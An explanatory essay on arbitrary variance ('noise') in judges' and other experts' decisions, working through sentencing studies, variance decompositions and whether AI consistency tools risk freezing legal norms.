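# Can AI systems reduce arbitrary variance in expert judgment without freezing norms?

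## What are arbitrary variance and frozen norms?

Judges, doctors, insurance underwriters and other experts often decide the same case differently simply because they are different people. In a 1977 survey, William Austin and Thomas Williams asked forty-seven judges what sentences they would recommend. For one burglary case, the recommendations ranged from five years in prison to thirty days and a $100 fine, according to a passage that Econlib quotes in its review of a book on the subject.

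Courts can all apply a rule in the same way long after most people have come to think it wrong. American federal law on cocaine came close to this. Courthouse News reports that under a rule Congress passed in 1986, 5 grams of crack brought the same mandatory five-year sentence as 500 grams of powder cocaine. FAMM (1994), a group that campaigns against mandatory sentences, objected to the US Sentencing Commission that 91.3 percent of the people sentenced for crack offenses in 1992 were African American. The 100-to-1 ratio was still law when the Senate Judiciary Committee held its hearing *Restoring Fairness to Federal Sentencing* (2009). Congress cut it to 18 to 1 in 2010. Senator Dick Durbin complained that sentencing policy had not changed with the scientific consensus on crack. Checking these sentences for inconsistency would not have revealed the problem, because two people with 5 grams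 of crack faced the same minimum whichever judge they drew.

AI systems are a proposed solution to the burglary problem because a program can give the same answer to the same facts every time. But a program that holds every decision to today's answer might keep doing so when the answer ought to change, and so produce more cases like the cocaine rule.

### Noise and bias

The burglary problem gets its current name from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* (2021), which defines noise as unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. Bias, in the statistical sense they use, is the average error of a set of judgments. They illustrate the difference with a bathroom scale, in a passage quoted in Simple Justice's *the sound of uniqueness* (2021). A scale is biased if it reads too high on average and noisy if it shows a different weight each time the same person steps on it, and a cheap scale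 is probably both.

In everyday speech, "bias" means the unfair treatment of a group, which is better called discrimination. Discrimination can produce noise as well as statistical bias. If nearly all judges are too harsh on a group, their shared harshness shows up in the average error, so it is bias. If only some judges are too harsh, the same defendant fares differently before different judges, and part of the harm shows up as noise. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, makes this point against the book it reviews, which treats discrimination as a form of statistical bias, separate from noise.

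A short formula connects noise and bias to the total error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average of the squared distances between the judgments and the right answer. Each error is the average error plus that judge's deviation from the average. When this sum is squared and averaged over the judges, the cross term vanishes because the deviations add up to zero. This leaves the square of the average error (bias²) plus the average squared deviation (noise²). In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak that the equation is "completely trivial" and yet extremely important. Equal amounts of noise and bias add equally to the error, and he suspected that noise is the larger of the two in many situations.

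An organization can measure noise without knowing the right answer. In what Kahneman and his coauthors call a noise audit, it gives the same realistic cases to employees who are supposed to be interchangeable and measures how much their answers differ. Bias is harder to measure because someone has to say what the answers should have been.

### Three judges and two cases

System noise is the whole spread among decision-makers who judge the same cases. It has two parts. Level noise arises because some decision-makers are harsher on average than others. Pattern noise arises because they respond differently to particular features of a case. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give examples from cancer treatment. An oncologist who always draws a larger target for the radiation than her colleagues do adds level noise. One who departs from them only on certain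 kinds of tumor adds pattern noise. The parts add up when squared:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

A small invented example shows how. Three judges each sentence the same two defendants, and the table gives the sentences in years.

| | Case A | Case B | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Judge 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Judge 3 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Case average | 4 | 8 | 6 |

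System variance measures the whole spread of the judges' sentences around each case's average. In case A the average is 4 years, and the judges differ from it by −2, 0 and +2. The squares of these differences are 4, 0 and 4, which average 8/3, or 2.67. In case B the average is 8 years and the judges differ from it by 0, −2 and +2, which again gives 2.67. Averaging the two cases gives a system variance of 2.67. This excludes the four-year gap between the cases, since a worse crime ought to bring a longer sentence.

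Level variance uses only the last column, which gives the judges' averages as 5, 5 and 8. The overall average is 6, so the differences from it are −1, −1 and +2. Their squares are 1, 1 and 4, which average 2, so the level variance is 2. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) also measures level noise from the spread of the judges' averages.

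Pattern variance is the part of system variance that judges' general severity doesn't explain. Judge 1 is one year more lenient than average, so the expected sentences are 3 years in case A (the case average of 4, less 1) and 7 in case B. The actual sentences were 2 and 8, which leaves differences of −1 and +1. Judge 2 has the same average and so the same expected sentences, but gave 4 and 6, which leaves +1 and −1. Judge 3 is two years harsher than average and gave the expected 6 and 10, so both differences are 0. The squared differences add up to 4, and dividing by the six sentences gives a pattern variance of 0.67. Adding the level variance of 2 gives the system variance of 2.67.

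These are variances, in squared years. Their square roots give about 1.41 years of level noise, 0.82 of pattern noise and 1.63 of system noise. If anything, this spread is modest. *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'* (Kahneman, 2021) describes a study in which the mean sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by more than 3.5 years on average over the same crime.

Judges 1 and 2 are equally severe on average, so a court administrator who compared only averages would think them interchangeable, yet they disagree by two years in both cases. Judge 1 may consistently take the type of crime in case B more seriously, which would be the stable part of pattern noise. Or Judge 1 may have been in a bad mood that afternoon, which would be occasion noise, the part that comes from passing circumstances. We can't tell which from one sentence per judge per case. The same judge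 would have to sentence the same case twice without remembering the first time. Level noise is larger than pattern noise in this example, but Kahneman and his coauthors find that pattern noise is usually larger.

### What a machine removes and what it keeps

Suppose the right sentences are 3 years in case A and 7 in case B. The judges' average is then a year too long in each case, so the bias is 1. The six errors are −1, +1 and +3 in case A, and +1, −1 and +3 in case B. Their squares add up to 22, so the average squared error is 22/6, or 3.67. This equals the bias squared (1) plus the system variance (2.67), as in the formula.

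If a machine replaces the judges and gives every defendant the panel's average, the sentence is 4 years in case A and 8 years in case B. The noise is zero because no sentence depends on which judge is drawn, but the bias is still 1. Mean squared error falls from 3.67 to 1, and this large gain in accuracy is the simplest argument for consistency tools. The remaining error is a shared error, the same mistake repeated in every case because one system decides them all. Every defendant now serves exactly one year too many, whereas the judges gave some too little and others far too much.

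The machine in the example had access to the panel's average, but a real system has to learn from whatever decisions its builders train it on. *Shutting Out Noise* describes a hypothetical model that learns only from the harshest judges. In the example that would be Judge 3, and the machine would give 6 years and 10 years to everyone. It would be consistent, but it would have a bias of 3 and a mean squared error of 9, more than twice that of the three judges who disagreed. Removing noise improves accuracy only if bias does not grow by more than noise shrinks.

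Adding more judges to the panel would not remove the effect of the shared year either. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) calculates how much error averaging removes when evaluators resemble one another. He splits each evaluator's error into bias, by which he means any lasting leaning (including level noise and stable pattern noise), and a chance part that is new at every judgment. If the biases of any two members correlate at ρ, averaging the views of k members reduces the variance of the bias only to a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)/k of what it was. For twelve people whose similar training gives a correlation of 0.9, that fraction is 0.91, so they remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent people would. The standard deviation of the chance part falls to 0.29 of a single member's, which makes the panel look far more precise even though it is almost as wrong as before. Averaging does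 not reduce any error common to all evaluators everywhere.

### Judgments that events can prove wrong

The "right" sentences of 3 and 7 years were stipulated for the example, which leaves open where right answers would come from in practice. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish two kinds of judgment. A predictive judgment can be checked against what later happens. A judge who expects a defendant to miss a court date can be proved wrong, but only if the defendant is released and then appears. An evaluative judgment rates how good or bad something is, or settles a trade-off between things that matter. How many years a burglary deserves is an evaluative question, so no later event can show that 3 years was the right answer.

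For predictions, researchers can therefore measure both terms of the formula, bias and noise. For evaluations, they can still measure noise by comparing judges with each other, but measuring bias requires a view about what the answer should have been. People who disagree about punishment will compute different biases from the same court sentences.

Variation in evaluative judgments need not reflect a disagreement over values. In *The outrage heuristic*, Sunstein (2024) looks back on studies in which people assessed personal injury cases. Groups of six or twelve people agreed closely, across race, income, age and education, when they rated their outrage on a bounded scale with words attached to the numbers. Their agreement collapsed when they had to turn the same outrage into a sum of money. If several groups rated a defendant's conduct a four, one might award $500,000, another $2 million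 and another $10 million. Dollars have no upper limit and nobody had told the groups what a "four" was worth, so each picked its own starting point. Much of that spread is noise by anyone's standard. Other cases are harder because somebody has to decide which variation is unwanted, and *Shutting Out Noise* questions why the lenient judges should count as the noisy ones.

The same review points out that a machine can replace an evaluative judgment with a predictive one. Choosing between two job candidates is an evaluation, but a model trained on past hiring decisions predicts which candidate the employer would have picked. Similarly, a sentencing model trained on past sentences predicts what judges would have done in the past. Events can confirm that its predictions are accurate, but that doesn't establish what the defendant deserves.

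### Norms and how courts change them

A norm is a standard people use to make or judge decisions, such as a legal rule or a shared moral view. In the example, the norm was "this crime deserves seven years", and the bias was the distance from it.

Courts keep norms steady through precedents, which are past decisions that later courts must follow or take into account, but they can also change norms by narrowing or overruling those decisions. Suppose a court has held that breaking into a garage counts as burglary of a home. In a later case about a garage three streets away from the house, the judge may decline to follow that decision because the new case differs in a way that matters. Lawyers call this distinguishing, and it leaves the old decision in force but applies it to fewer cases. A court with the authority to do so can go further and overrule the decision, declaring that it no longer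 states the law.

Norms also differ in how much they settle in advance. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes the outcome, while a standard, such as "drive reasonably", leaves it to the judgment of whoever applies it. Rules are good at removing noise. In his interview with Nesterak, Kahneman gives the example of the Apgar score, a short checklist for the health of newborns, which he says eliminates noise "almost perfectly" among physicians. Standards are noisier because people interpret words like "reasonable" differently, but a standard's meaning can change as opinion changes, without anyone rewriting the text.

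A rule that considers too few facts will also often give identical sentences to offenders who differ substantially. The encyclopedia article *Sentencing* reports that critics of free-ranging judicial discretion complain of this as well as of different sentences for similar offenders. Marvin Frankel, the federal judge whose book made the case for sentencing guidelines, wanted something between such a rule and unguided discretion. He explained in *This Week's Citation Classic* that judges would still weigh the defendant's individual characteristics, but would use weights approximated in the guidelines, "not varying with judicial tastes."

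### Three kinds of AI system

"AI" covers systems that treat norms in quite different ways, and three kinds matter most for expert judgment.

Some systems are rules written as code. A programmer spells out the conditions and the computer applies them, as in a flowchart for deciding whether a federal court may hear a lawsuit between citizens of different states. The same input always gives the same output. People can read and edit the code that states the norm, and the norm stays the same until someone changes it.

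A risk score is a statistical estimate, usually computed from records of past defendants, of how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. People have to choose what the score predicts. *Shutting Out Noise* discusses one tool that the news organization ProPublica found rated Black defendants as high risk much more often than white defendants. The company behind the tool answered that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Both claims can be true because the tool predicted arrests, which reflect where police look as well as who commits crimes. People also have to decide how high a risk justifies detention, which is a question about norms that the score doesn't settle.

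Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that have learned from very large amounts of text and can answer questions and draft documents. A judge could ask one to propose a sentence and give reasons for it. An LLM picks up its norms from the text, from further training by its developers and from the instructions it receives, rather than from a written list of conditions. Its consistency needs to be tested because it usually chooses its words partly at random and may give different answers to the same question.

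### When the right answer moves

A frozen norm is one that stays in force after the reasons or public support for it have changed, because the system applying it is hard to change. A norm can be old without being frozen, like the ban on burglary, which people still want.

The three-judge example shows why a frozen norm is easy to overlook. If people come to believe years later, for good reasons, that the crime in case B deserves 4 years instead of 7, and the machine still gives 8, its error in that case grows from one year to four, and its squared error from 1 to 16. But its noise is still zero, so a noise audit, which doesn't compare sentences with the right answer, would give the same perfect result as before.

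Disagreement among the human judges does not by itself correct the bias. If they keep giving 8, 6 and 10 years, they have the same four-year bias plus noise, for a mean squared error of 18.67. But a lawyer can present the new reasons to any one of them, and that judge can give 4 years next week if the law allows it. With the machine, the change has to come from whoever controls the code, data or training, or from someone with the authority to set its answer aside. The question is whether the variance can fall while the norm stays open to revision.

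## How much do experts disagree about the same case?

Marvin Frankel's case against unguided discretion rested mostly on anecdotes. His own colleagues supplied the first good measurement of how much judges disagree. In the spring of 1974, the federal trial judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, sentenced the same defendants on paper. Frankel chaired the subcommittee that organized the experiment. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reports the results. Earlier researchers had compared judges who sentenced different people, so they couldn't be sure whether a long sentence came from a harsh judge or a worse crime.

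### Fifty judges and twenty files

Fifty judges took part, and most received about thirty presentence reports, the files that probation officers prepare on a convicted person, at five a week. They normally gave about that many sentences in half a year. The first twenty reports were real, with the names and dates changed, and the organizers picked them to resemble the circuit's ordinary work. The table shows the prison terms in three of these cases, leaving out fines and any probation added to a prison term.

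| | Harshest | Sixth harshest | Median | Sixth most lenient | Most lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 20 years | 15 years | 10 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years | 15 years | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Drug possession | 2 years | 2 years | 1 year | 3 months | probation |

A few eccentric judges can't explain this spread, because the sixth harshest and sixth most lenient sentences are still far apart. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges split on whether the defendant should go to prison at all. Without the five sentences at each extreme, they still split in 12. Parole would have softened some of the differences in length, but in the extortion case the minimum time before parole still ranged from one year to six years and eight months. Parole also would not have helped a defendant who went to prison when another judge would have given probation.

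The 32 judges who had served more than five years disagreed about as much as the whole group did. Partridge and Eldridge also found no sign that regular discussion brought judges closer together. Judges in the Eastern District of New York normally consulted two colleagues before passing a sentence, and all ten who took part had done this for at least two years. They still disagreed widely when they sentenced alone for the experiment.

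In Partridge and Eldridge's 1974 study, most of the disagreement came from judges being harsher than their colleagues in some cases and more lenient in others, which is now called pattern noise. Less of it came from some judges being harsh or lenient in every case, which is a popular explanation. Partridge and Eldridge ranked 50 judges from 1 (harshest) to 50 (most lenient) in each of thirteen cases. A judge who was always in the middle would average 25.5, and 29 of the judges averaged within three points of that. But 26 of those 29 were among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in at least one other. One judge gave the most lenient sentence in one case and the second harshest in another. Only two judges were harsh throughout, and only one was lenient throughout.

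The experiment also tested the effect of advice in two further cases. Half of the judges saw a sentence recommended by the probation office, and the other half saw the same file without it. The recommendation made no statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence that judges ignore advice, because the test could generally detect only gaps of around 40 percentage points or more between the two halves, and the officer who signed the recommendation was fictitious.

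An obvious weakness of the design is that the sentences were hypothetical. A judge who is inclined to be tough may be tougher when there is no family to hurt, and a few of the sentences were unlawful, which suggests that some judges took less care than usual. Partridge and Eldridge thought that this might exaggerate the disagreement slightly, but they found much the same spread when they looked only at experienced judges and familiar kinds of crime. They also noted that real probation officers describe similar defendants differently. Giving every judge an identical file removed that source of variation, which probably made the disagreement look smaller.

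### Level noise and pattern noise among 208 judges

Kahneman's figure of a 3.5-year difference between the sentences of two randomly chosen judges comes from a 1979 national survey. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, sent interviewers to the chambers of 264 federal judges and analyzed the sentences that 208 of them gave in sixteen invented cases. Each case was a card with seven facts. One described a bank robber aged 18 to 24 with no record, who had followed the lead of others, taken less than $1,000 and pleaded guilty; a victim was seriously hurt. The judges had to give the time the offender should actually serve, so they did not need to guess what a parole board would do.

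UBS, in a profile of Kahneman, puts the gap at four years instead. Either way, the gap was at least half the average prison term of 84 months.

Clancy and colleagues then divided up the variance, much as in the three-judge example, except that they also counted the differences between cases.

| | Facts of the case | Judge's general severity | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to imprison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
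| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Size of fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

The facts of the case explain 45 percent of the variance in prison terms, and people want this variation. The judge's general severity explains 21 percent, which is level noise. There are also interactions, in which a particular judge reacts unusually strongly or weakly to a particular fact. These are mostly pattern noise, though Clancy and colleagues say that they also include some effects of facts combining with each other. Excluding the 45 percent explained by the facts, level noise accounts for about 38 percent of the remaining variance and pattern noise for up to 62 percent.

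Disagreements over particular facts explained 22.8 of the 34 points, which alone is slightly more than the level noise. The type of crime accounted for 11.7 points, because judges had quite different views of how serious bank robbery is compared with fraud. The offender's record accounted for another 4.8 and the amount of money for 2.3. The interactions also include any occasion noise, which can't be separated out because each judge sentenced each case only once.

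The facts of the case explained 1 percent of the variation in how long an offender would spend under supervision, and nearly all the rest depended on who the judge was.

These percentages would change with different cases. The designers chose extremes, such as amounts under $1,000 or over $100,000, and no arrests or a dozen. If the sixteen cases had been more alike, the facts would have explained less of the variance and the judges more. A real file also contains far more than seven facts, and Clancy and colleagues warned that their figures indicate disagreement but don't precisely measure the disparity in real sentences.

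### Sentencing for a career

*Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) analyzed the judgments of 232 candidates in the Polish judicial exam, in which every candidate has to sentence the same offender. Andrzej Uhl, a doctoral student at Cambridge, used the exam because he doubted that busy judges pay much attention to invented cases. In an interview with the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, he called judges' answers to such cases "cheap talk". The exam candidates had six and a half hours, a court file of over 100 pages and a strong reason to be careful, since the result affected their careers.

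The candidates still disagreed about sentencing. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54 percent gave a suspended prison sentence, 30 percent community service, 9 percent a prison term to be served and 5 percent a fine. For the same theft, some imposed a fine worth about six Big Macs and others four months in prison.

This largely answers the objection that judges in experiments disagree because they aren't trying, but other objections remain. The candidates were at the start of their careers, and experience might have taught them what their colleagues usually do, although it had not done so for the judges in the Second Circuit. They were also writing for examiners, and no lawyer was arguing for a different sentence.

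### Real cases, which are never identical

Two judges rarely decide the same real case, so researchers look for courts that assign cases more or less at random. If each judge receives a few hundred cases this way, their caseloads should be about equally serious on average, and a large difference in outcomes has to come from the judges.

Experts can differ enormously in how they decide similar cases. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared immigration judges in Miami who were deciding Colombians' asylum claims. One judge granted asylum to 5 percent of applicants and another to 88 percent. Because the judges shared a court and the applicants shared a nationality, it is hard to explain the gap by one judge having much stronger claims to decide. These two judges were the extremes, however, and a typical pair would be closer together.

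Differences in ordinary criminal courts are smaller but common. In TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, researchers at Syracuse University compared judges within each federal courthouse, using data up to December 2020. Half of the courthouses had median differences of 16 months or more in prison sentences. The researchers acknowledge that special circumstances might explain some of these differences.

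However, comparing caseloads misses much of the noise. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, two of whom worked at the US Sentencing Commission, think it reveals only a small part. Averages hide pattern noise, as with Judges 1 and 2 in the three-judge example, and pattern noise was the larger part of the noise in both classic experiments.

Panels of judges can reveal disagreement in real cases, because several judges vote on the same defendant. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes a study of more than 2,900 such cases. Judges who were generally stricter often voted for the more lenient outcome when a usually milder colleague did not. On average, though, the judges who voted for a tough sentence were still the stricter ones. Panel members may influence each other, so their votes could show less disagreement than if each judge decided alone.

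### Do Houston's magistrates follow a formula?

Another approach is to infer each judge's habits from past decisions and predict how that judge would have decided other judges' cases. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* with 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates held bail hearings, mostly for the more serious misdemeanors, and decided whether to release people on a promise to return or require money first. They accepted the promise in 17.5 percent of the 22,361 cases.

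The researchers first built many small decision trees for each magistrate. A decision tree is a short flowchart of questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has an earlier warrant. They kept every tree that predicted the magistrate's rulings about as well as the best one. For about 18 percent of the rulings, every tree they kept made the wrong prediction. When the researchers read the paperwork for 100 of these rulings, they found errors on forms, charges in other counties and details of the crime that the database lacked. In two cases of family assault with similar records, for example, a magistrate had released only the defendant whose attack was less severe.

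Manchanda and colleagues call these cases noise because their models could not learn from them. But how badly someone was beaten is a relevant fact, so a magistrate who responds to it is not introducing unwanted variation. A system trained on the same database would treat the two assaults alike.

They removed these cases and fitted one tree to each magistrate's remaining decisions, allowing at most five questions in a row. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85 percent of the rulings. The magistrates' decisions do look somewhat formulaic, but this result overstates how much, because the researchers had already removed the rulings that similar trees could not predict. Before that removal, the best tree's accuracy ranged from about 60 to 99 percent across magistrates.

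The formulas differed between magistrates. Age mattered for all 21 magistrates and the number of earlier warrants for 19. Whether the defendant was African American was among the fifteen most important variables for 12 of them. This is a reason to look for discrimination but doesn't prove it, because race may stand in for something missing from the database. The models for Judge 16 were wrong about 6 percent of the time on that magistrate's own cases, and much more often on the cases of Judges 1 and 8. Models of Judges 4 and 9 gave different answers for 94 percent of defendants aged 24 or younger, but the two magistrates never ruled on the same people, so this measures disagreement between the models only.

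In a final test using actual rulings, the researchers took a case and found two similar ones, one decided by the same magistrate and one by a different magistrate. The same magistrate reached the same result as in the original case 76 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for a different magistrate.

Whether 55 percent is close to random guessing, as Manchanda and colleagues describe it, depends on the mix of outcomes in the matched cases. Two magistrates who each refused 82.5 percent of defendants at random would agree 71 percent of the time. The gap between 76 and 55 percent is more informative than either number, because facts missing from the database should lower both. The gap is probably still somewhat too large, because removing the unexplained cases took out many of the decisions in which magistrates departed from their own habits, making each magistrate look more consistent.

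### Underwriters and pathologists

Noise also occurs outside courts. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* describes an audit at an insurance company in which underwriters set premiums for the same realistic customers. In the median comparison, two underwriters' premiums differed by 55 percent of their average (for example, $9,500 and about $16,700). The company's executives had expected a difference of about 10 percent. Judges may disagree about the purpose of punishment, but these underwriters all worked for one company, which could lose money whether a premium was too high or too low.

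In medicine, the same expert can judge the same case twice, which almost never happens in courts. In a 2016 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, Kahneman and three coauthors cite evidence that when pathologists assessed the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their two sets of ratings was 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Squaring it gives 0.37, so a pathologist's first ratings accounted for only 37 percent of the variance in the second. This is occasion noise, and because the biopsies were identical, there is no need to guess whether the two cases were really alike.

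### The hungry judges

The best-known claim about occasion noise in court comes from a study in which no case was judged twice. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, examined rulings by Israeli parole boards. The boards granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a meal break, then became lenient again afterward. The researchers suggested that tired judges fall back on the status quo, which in these cases meant denying parole.

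Within months, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the cases did not come up in random order. They had talked to lawyers, a judge and other staff, and learned that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session. If those prisoners have weaker cases or present them less well, the success rate will fall as the break approaches, even if nobody is hungry. Andreas Glöckner suggested another possible cause in 2016. Granting parole takes longer than refusing it, so a board that avoids starting a long case just before lunch will fill the last slots with refusals. His simulations showed that this could produce at least part of the drop. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argued that the original effect was too large to be believable.

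The records show the drop, but people dispute how much of it, if any, comes from hunger or fatigue. Glöckner and Lakens both think the original study overstates the effect. Later work has also found order effects that tiredness doesn't readily explain. Ori Plonsky and colleagues (2023) studied 386,109 American asylum decisions and 20,796 jury decisions from eighteenth-century London, and suggest that people may be trying to appear consistent with their earlier rulings. Konstantin Chatziathanasiou warned in 2022 that the hungry judge effect is a poor reason to bring AI into the law.

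Meal breaks make a bad natural experiment because the people who run the session decide which cases come just before a break. Football results are better because clerks don't schedule cases around them. Sunstein told UChicago News that data on sports results and the weather suggest that passing moods affect judgments.

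## Which disagreements are arbitrary, and which are about values?

Nobody defends letting a football result affect a criminal sentence. Most differences between judges are harder to classify, and the definition of noise doesn't help much. Noise is defined as unwanted variation, so someone still has to decide which variation is unwanted, and measuring how much sentences vary can't settle that.

### The lenient judge

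The review *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* argues that the word "unwanted" let Kahneman and his coauthors avoid the hard question of why lenient judges count as the source of noise when most judges are about average.

Suppose nine judges would give a burglar 6 years and a tenth would give 3. The average is 5.7 years, so nine judges are 0.3 away from it and the tenth is 2.7 away. After squaring, the tenth judge accounts for 90 percent of the variance. But if nine judges had chosen 3 years and one had chosen 6, the harsh judge would account for 90 percent. The minority accounts for most of the variance in both cases, whatever the merits of its view. In the first case, the variance would disappear whether the tenth judge moved to 6 years or the other nine moved to 3.

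Kahneman and his coauthors have a good reply if there is a right sentence that nobody knows. Moving everyone to the average reduces the mean squared error, as in the three-judge example. Even if the tenth judge is exactly right, the error falls from 8.1 to 7.29 when all ten give 5.7 years, because the other nine are now slightly less wrong.

This reply depends on how we measure error. The economist John Kay, in *Book Review*, objects that the average minimizes error only because Kahneman and his coauthors chose to square the errors. If we added up the distances instead, the best single sentence for the ten judges would be the median, 6 years. Squaring also treats a year too many as being as bad as a year too few. The book acknowledges that the two errors are rarely equally bad, and Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021) quotes the book's example of a company estimating how much weight an elevator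 can carry, where a low estimate is expensive but a high one could be catastrophic. Someone who thinks an undeserved year in prison is worse than an undeserved year of freedom would want a sentence below the average.

A more serious difficulty is that there may be no single right sentence for a crime. Kahneman and his coauthors concede, in another passage that Prospect quotes, that the error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", and sentencing a burglar is an evaluative judgment. The reviewer still thinks it is right to call uneven sentencing unfair, and I think the argument for making judges agree has to rest more on fairness than on accuracy.

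### From moods to moral views

Occasion noise is arbitrary on any view. Kay defends differences between judges as legitimate, but even he calls it intolerable for judges to be more severe before lunch than after. A judge who learned that the weather had added six months to a sentence could not justify the extra months.

A judge can also have good reason to give a different answer the second time, after rethinking the question. Waldron (2008), in *Lucky in Your Judge*, imagines a judge who applies one understanding of justice on Monday and an improved one on Tuesday. An auditor who compared only the two sentences would mistake this change for occasion noise.

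Level noise has more mixed causes. One judge may be harsher than another by temperament. Or the two may agree about how serious each crime is but use the scale of years differently, as Sunstein's groups felt the same outrage but awarded very different sums. But a lenient judge may have concluded, after years of reading the evidence, that long prison terms do little good. All three causes would look the same in a table of average sentences.

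Stable pattern noise has the widest range of causes. A judge may be hard on burglars for an idiosyncratic reason, such as once having had his own house burgled. He may discriminate against defendants whose caste he recognizes, an example adapted from *Shutting Out Noise*. Or he may be hard on burglars because he believes burglary does more lasting damage than his colleagues realize.

This last kind could be a large part of what researchers have measured. In the 1979 survey of federal judges, about a third of the interactions came from judges reacting differently to the type of crime. Informed, reasonable people disagree about how serious fraud is compared with bank robbery, though the survey can't show how many judges had a considered view.

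### A robber aged 19 or 35

Changing one fact at a time can reveal what a disagreement is about. In this example, four judges read two versions of an invented robbery file, some weeks apart and mixed in with other files. The robber is 35 in one version and 19 in the other, and nothing else differs. The table gives their sentences in years.

| | Robber aged 35 | Robber aged 19 | Change for youth |
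|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Judge B | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Judge C | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Judge D | 8 | 6 | −2 |

A and D take two years off for youth, while B and C take nothing off. An auditor needs both files to see this. From the file on the 19-year-old alone, A would seem to agree with C, and B with D. A and C both give the 19-year-old 4 years, but A does so by reducing the sentence for youth, whereas C is lenient with the older robber too.

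The method from the three-judge example gives a level variance of 1.25 and a pattern variance of 0.25 here. All of the pattern variance comes from the split over youth. An auditor who reported this pattern variance as noise would be calling at least one side's view of youth a defect.

The auditor can't tell from two files why A and D give the reduction, so the auditor has to change other facts. If the judges read the same files again months later and A no longer gives the reduction, it was probably occasion noise. If D gives it only to white defendants, it is discrimination. If A explains that young people are impulsive and therefore less to blame, A should take less off for a 19-year-old who spent a month planning the robbery. If the reduction stays at two years, A is probably following a habit and supplying the reason afterward.

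Suppose A's reduction passes all these tests. When asked the same questions, B says that the victim suffers just as much whatever the robber's age. A fifth judge might add time for youth, because people tend to commit fewer crimes with age and this robber has more of the risky years ahead. Kay lists deterrence, retribution, reform and preventing further crimes as goals of sentencing, and thinks judges can legitimately give them different weights. These judges weigh the goals differently, and no further facts about the robbery would show which of them is mistaken.

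The method needs many files, and judges who know they are in a study may hide a prejudice that affects their real sentences.

### Thirteen French judges

Real rulings avoid that problem, though nobody can change one fact and rerun the case. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, used 18,937 French appeal rulings on whether children should live with their mother, their father or both in turn after their parents separate. French law lists factors that judges may consider, such as the child's wishes and violence between the parents, but doesn't specify how much weight to give each one.

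Zambrano had an LLM extract the facts from the texts. He trained one model for each of the thirteen presiding judges with the most rulings, and a general model on the rulings of everyone else. If judges were interchangeable, the general model should have predicted each judge's rulings about as well as that judge's own model, or better, since it had many times more data. When the models were random forests, which combine many decision trees, the judge's own model did better on new cases for all thirteen judges. Its advantage on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100, averaged about 5 points and ranged from 0.2 to 14.6. With two other methods, the judge's own model did better for nine of the thirteen.

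The judges also seemed to weigh the facts differently. In the model of a judge whom Zambrano calls Echevin, practical matters accounted for about 31 percent of the predictive weight and the parents' behavior for about 2 percent. For the judge he calls Kochias, practical matters accounted for 9 percent and behavior for 11 percent. Perhaps Kochias thinks a parent's behavior matters more to a child than an undisturbed routine, which would be a considered view on something the law leaves open. But these figures describe what helped a model predict, and the two judges may have received different kinds of cases.

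Zambrano's conclusion that predicting a case requires "learning the judge" as well as the law may be too strong. Eleven of the thirteen judges worked in a single city, so a judge's model may partly have learned about local families and lawyers. Judge Echevin's model also predicted Judge Anatole's rulings better than Anatole's own model did.

Still, his approach uses a judge's identity as information, whereas a noise audit treats it as a nuisance. People who know about a pattern could challenge it by asking Kochias to defend the weight given to behavior, or by asking a higher court to rule on it. French law makes this difficult. Since 2019, reusing judges' names to analyze, compare or predict their professional practices has been a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, so Zambrano replaced the names with words from a dictionary.

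### Treating like cases alike

People who call such differences unfair usually appeal to the principle that courts should treat like cases alike. This ancient principle has long been hard to apply. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observed that everyone wants distribution according to merit but people disagree about what merit is. Democrats identified it with being a free man, supporters of oligarchy with wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy with excellence. In the *Politics*, he argued that a thing's purpose can sometimes settle the matter. For example, the best flutes should go to the best players, not the best-born, because noble birth doesn't improve anyone's playing.

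In the "Justice and Morality" chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that the principle of treating like cases alike is an "empty form" until somebody establishes which likenesses matter. Any two people are alike in some ways and different in others. We think a murderer's sanity should affect the punishment, for example, but hair color should not. Hart therefore divided justice into a constant part, the principle itself, and a varying part, the standard for deciding which cases are alike.

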